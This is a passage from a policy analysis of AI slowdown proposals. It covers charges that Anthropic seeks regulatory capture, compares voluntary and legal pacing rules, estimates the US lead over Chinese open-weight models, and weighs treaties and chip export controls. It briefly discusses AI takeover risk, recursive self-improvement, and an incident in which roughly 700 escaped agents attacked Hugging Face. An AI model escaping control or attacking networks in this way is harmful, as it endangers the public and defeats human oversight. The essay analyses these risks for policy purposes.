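Rules can protect the companies that have to follow them. Suppose a compulsory audit costs $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of revenue for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was $65 billion in August, but 20% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million.

Sacks has accused Anthropic of exploiting this since October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. He said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). In August 2026, Sacks said an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving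 licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

Erick Erickson's Patriot Post column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) develops the charge. Erickson says Claude wrote nearly all of it, so it is better as a source of arguments than of facts. The column points out that Amodei's September essay asked for audits, which large companies can easily afford, and didn't mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does. It adds that some of Anthropic's investors also fund groups that call for AI regulation, and that an AI agency would draw its experts from those groups. Timing has also raised suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June paper appeared days after the company had reportedly filed to sell shares.

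Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but still objects to letting him set the pace. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company will revise them if they get in its way. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replies to people who think AI companies invented the danger. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, now campaign about the risk, while LeCun runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he hired an adviser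 who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid an arms race.

The accusers also have interests. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) examined more than 10,000 tweets attacking AI safety advocates and found that accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House produced or promoted much of the campaign, although some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry.

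Alexander's evidence is convincing on whether the fear is genuine. It doesn't answer Karpf, because a company can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the rules that suit it. It is more useful to ask who would lose under each rule:

| Rule | Effect on the leaders | Effect on smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period for frontier models only | Slows their research | Lets them catch up |
| Audits for every developer | Small cost relative to revenue | Large cost relative to revenue |
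| Approval before any release | Delays that a large staff can manage | Could keep a challenger off the market |
| Limits on open-weight models | Less cheap competition | Could end their business |
| Strict product liability | Costs grow with sales and harm | Low costs at first, but one big claim could be fatal |

Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. The waiting period he proposed in November does that. The threshold in Anthropic's October draft seems less consistent with that aim, at least as Sacks describes the bill.

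Erickson's column mentions the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes and admitted no new major carrier in 40 years. Congress ended that control in 1978, and new airlines soon entered the market even though they still had to satisfy a separate safety regulator. An AI agency that checked safety would likewise threaten competition less than one that decided who could enter the market.

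Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval process. From 9 December 2026, European law treats software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. But these rules compensate only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't have used them to recover its losses from the July break-in.

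### Why a law might be fairer

Only a law can restrain a company that would never volunteer, and Section 2 showed that one such company can be enough to make the others race. Amodei wants compulsory evaluators for this reason. When the employees' statement appeared in July, the most common complaint was that the signers could stop the work themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked them with the words "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". But development continues at the employer when an employee stops working, and at rivals when a whole company does. A stronger objection to compulsion is that a law has gaps too, because some developers will relabel their research or work under another government.

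Equal duties would also stop a careful company from losing customers by waiting. But they may not reward it for being careful. If every developer had to keep capability research to 5% of its computing power, a developer that made its models much safer would gain nothing. AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to limit each company's assessed risk, so that safer companies could move faster. It warns that this would rely on assessors' judgement, which a hostile government could use to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is harder to abuse. American officials have already acted on a single company's model, Anthropic's Fable 5. Kahn mentions that in June the administration temporarily moved to restrict foreign access to it.

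A third argument is that no company has the authority to expose the public to a high risk of disaster without its consent. A disaster could kill people who never used AI and own no shares in the companies that make it. AI Futures Project uses illustrative figures to show how a limit on risk might work. It supposes that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI permanently takes over, and that regulation could lower this to about 40%. Each of three companies could then run a risk of roughly 1% a month. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

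Delay would also harm the public. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and people with such diseases have as much right to a say as anyone else. Their interests don't always conflict with a slowdown, since a company could limit AI research while putting more staff and chips into medicine. The argument from consent is about who should decide, so an elected legislature could legitimately choose to go fast.

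Finally, a company shouldn't judge its own compliance, and Karpf doubts that evaluators it admits voluntarily can do so either. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thinks evaluators paid a fifth of that would soon apply to work there, and evaluators paid the same would depend on Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's work for Enron, whose books the accounting firm approved before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

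The Enron example supports a narrower conclusion than Karpf draws from it. American law required Enron to have an outside auditor, but Enron chose and paid Andersen, which also earned large consulting fees from the company. A law requiring AI evaluators would have the same weakness if each developer could choose its own.

### Mixed designs

Several proposals would combine the companies' knowledge with the force of law. In one design, companies write the standards and the government enforces them, as California does with safety frameworks under SB 53. This lets the rules change quickly, but a company can write itself an easy rule or remove a difficult one. Brokerage firms face a stricter version, in which FINRA writes the rules but the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of them. AI companies could likewise draft a common waiting period for a federal agency to approve and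 make compulsory. This could still entrench today's leading companies, because they would do most of the drafting.

Governments can also rely too heavily on a company's expertise when they check compliance. In June Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which lets aircraft makers' employees do some of its certification work. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that the agency had delegated too much to Boeing, and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about a new flight-control system.

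A "regulatory market", which Amodei also considers, would use licensed private assessors, much like the competing verifiers in Section 9. To keep developers from choosing the most lenient assessor, AI Futures Project would have several examine each company and combine their estimates, using the same weights for all companies. Developers could still put pressure on the assessors. The government would also need to find several competent organisations, and few exist.

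Another approach is to pass a rule now that takes effect only if AI research speeds up dangerously. Fist and Khan suggest agreeing on specific thresholds in advance, partly because people disagree about whether AI will ever reach them. A sceptic who expects slow progress gives up little by accepting such a rule. A limit on using new models in AI research has a similar advantage without needing a threshold, since it restricts developers more when progress is fast. AI Futures Project suggests that companies might use only models at least nine months old for this research.

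Both ideas address much of the objection that it is too early to slow down. But sceptics who accepted a threshold because they never expected AI to reach it would have strong reason to dispute the measurement when AI reached it.

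## Rivals outside the agreement or the law

A federal law could make every American developer slow down, but it couldn't stop DeepSeek or Zhipu from training models in China. It could ban their products from the American market, though people elsewhere could still use them. A voluntary pact would leave more developers free to continue at full speed, because it binds only the companies that sign. Either kind of slowdown would reduce the participants' lead over everyone else.

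### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a follower would need L months to reach the leader's present level. Each month the follower makes one month's progress, while the leader has slowed down and makes only a fraction s of that. The gap shrinks by 1 − s each month, so the lead is gone after

L/(1 − s) months.

| Leader's speed | 3-month lead lasts | 6-month lead lasts | 12-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
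| Stopped | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half speed | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

If both companies would otherwise move at the same speed, a leader that is L months ahead can delay its own progress by L months in total before the follower draws level. Slowing down gently makes the lead last longer but doesn't increase the total delay. For example, a company with a three-month lead could stop completely for three months or work at half speed for six, and either way it would end up three months behind where it would have been.

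The formula treats the follower as independent, which Chinese developers are not. They can read what American companies publish, and they can train their own models on the answers of American ones (distillation). Suppose a share c of the follower's progress comes from copying, and this part slows down when the leader does. The follower then moves at (1 − c) + cs, and the lead lasts

L/((1 − c)(1 − s)) months.

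If half of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, a leader with a three-month lead can run at half speed for 12 months before being caught, instead of six, and so can delay itself by six months instead of three. The true share is unknown. The effect would also take time to appear, because the follower could keep learning from models already on sale and papers already published.

### How large the lead is

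Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which are available only through the developer's service. The usual method is to find the first closed model that scored as well as the best open one and count the months between them. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, this gap is a rough measure of the American lead.

The best open-weight model in June 2026, China's GLM-5.2, scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability as of October. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier found a gap of four to seven months in the same field, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's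 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Estimate | What the models had to do | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | A general set of tests | 3.4 months |
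| Epoch AI, May 2026 | A general set of tests | 4 months on average |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the tests cover. A general index averages many abilities, so a Chinese model can come close overall and still be well behind at hacking. The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions end up in its training data.

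The estimate also depends on when it is made, because the gap changes whenever someone releases a strong model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* records a gap on the Artificial Analysis index of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for the later DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The real lead may be longer than any of these figures, because they cover only models that the public can use. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview before its release. If American companies used their best models internally for three months before releasing them and a Chinese company released its own immediately, a measured gap of three months would mean a real gap of six. Chinese developers may also hold models back, which would bring the real gap closer to the measured one. A follower with fewer chips might also need more than six months to match six months of the leader's progress.

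Whether a policy seems to preserve a lead over rivals can depend on which estimate of that lead is used. Lifland projected that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would cause a delay of three and a half to five months, which is longer than a three-month lead but shorter than one of six or seven months.

### The argument from China

In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without giving up America's lead in AI. In his November essay he added that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If democracies must stay ahead, they can slow down on their own only as far as their lead allows.

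Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two, but thinks the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers progress independently, a one-year delay would use up even a 12-month lead. They would therefore have to slow down too, either under an agreement or because they lack chips. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement and to restrict China's access to chips.

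In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead should cover, and how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh those factors, the United States might not be able to control it either.

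A small lead would matter more if AI soon began to improve itself very quickly, because three months could then mean a large gap in capability. But the leader would also be most likely to lose control of its AI in that case. The argument for staying ahead is therefore strongest for people who expect fast progress and trust the leading company to handle it.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin sympathizes with the Chinese developers whom American companies accuse of "distillation attacks". He thinks that if AI matters as much to prosperity as the Industrial Revolution did, it is natural to want all of humanity to share it, instead of letting a few people in one country decide who gets it.

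### Does China want to slow down?

Being behind in AI could make China either more or less willing to agree to a pause. The supporter of a pause in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* argues that China has good reason to call off a race it expects to lose. But an agreed freeze would also keep China in second place, and in the experiment described in Section 2, players who fell behind turned to unsafe development.

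Some official Chinese writing does show concern about AI. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI pursuing unintended aims, and that humanity might not survive. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks no Chinese outlet of such standing had described the danger so strongly before. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that Beijing's AI safety framework also warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress. The Straits Times reported in September that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe (*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026).

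However, the *Qiushi* essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Chinese companies are still pressing ahead. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese companies seem to jacquesthibs to take human-level AI seriously but not yet to expect AI far beyond it. If so, they may see most of the benefits and little of the danger, which would put them in the prisoner's dilemma.

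When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The lack of an agreement therefore can't be blamed on China alone. But a country that is behind benefits from rules that restrain the one ahead, so Xi's appeal would be stronger evidence that China is willing to coordinate if China had first slowed its own companies.

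### The incident hotline

The US and Chinese governments have started by working on AI emergencies. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week, both sides had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026; Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Bessent later said the dialogue would also cover testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

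A prompt warning could help one country protect its networks from agents that had escaped in the other. But by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Also, a government can report only what it knows, and early accounts of the Hugging Face attack missed nearly all of the roughly 700 agents involved.

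The hotline doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, though it may make later agreements easier. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to cap their long-range missiles until 1972. A nine-year wait would be far too long if AI progresses as fast as Amodei fears.

### What a treaty could add

According to ABC News, Amodei's September essay describes several levels of agreement with China. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses is the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

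| Agreement | Why a country might keep it anyway | What the other country could see |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI to make biological weapons | Terrorists could threaten both countries | What released models will help with, but not secret state research |
| Tests before release | The tests also protect its own public | How a released model behaves, but not one in internal use |
| A limit on recursive self-improvement | It fears losing control of its own AI | Very little without access to company records |

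Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compares this to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country with a deterrent. The comparison has two weaknesses. Satellite images could be used to count missile silos, but they can't show how a company uses AI in its research. The missile caps also came when the two sides were roughly equal, whereas Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead.

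A treaty could still reach nearly every company near the frontier, which neither an American pact nor an American law can do, because each government could order its own developers to slow down. The governments could also agree on the terms before an emergency. The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* suggests a shared "red line" that would start a pause and "green lines" for ending it, with existing models still in use. The same essay quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and finally the rest of the world.

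No authority stands above the American and Chinese governments. If one cheats, the other's main response is to race again, and that threat deters cheating only if somebody detects it quickly. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and went on to run a huge secret weapons programme that Russia acknowledged only in 1992. An unverified limit on AI research would be at least as easy to break, and American officials might expect leaks and lawsuits to expose their own side's cheating sooner than China's.

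In early December Amodei said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted that such an agreement would last. He preferred national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation (EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026)). He was slightly more open to a halt than in his essay of 30 November, where he rejected even a pause.

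### Chip controls

Export controls on advanced chips could make a slowdown last longer by slowing the follower. Suppose a Chinese developer needs six months at its current speed to reach an American leader's present position, and the controls cut that speed by 30%. If the leader worked at half speed, it would stay ahead for 6/(0.7 − 0.5), or 30 months, instead of 12 without the controls. At 70% of full speed, it could keep its lead indefinitely.

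Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power partly because of these controls. It cites an estimate that Huawei would reach 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports. This comparison overstates China's disadvantage, because Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips. Even so, one might expect a country so short of chips to trail by more than a few months. Anthropic says the gap is small because Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent computing power in foreign data centres and distil American models.

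It is hard to say how much of the lead comes from the controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's shortage of computing power partly to a lack of capital. The United States tightened its rules on 16 November, including for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The best chip China can buy with a licence is still Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

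Export controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) predicted that the new curbs would test a fragile détente. In September the United States kept export controls out of the talks on AI incidents, so it could not offer to relax them in return for Chinese restraint. Beijing may conclude that slowing down together while Washington keeps its advantage in chips would leave China behind permanently.

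The November summit suggests that controls don't rule out all cooperation. Three days after the new restrictions, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. But both countries probably gave up little by making that promise. They would give up far more by limiting the pace of development, and China might well demand better access to chips in exchange.

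That offer may lose its value over time. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. As long as China needs foreign chips, the United States can use them to bargain, and inspectors can start counting chips from the sellers' records. If Chinese factories caught up, the United States would lose that bargaining power, and inspectors would need access to the factories as well as the data centres.
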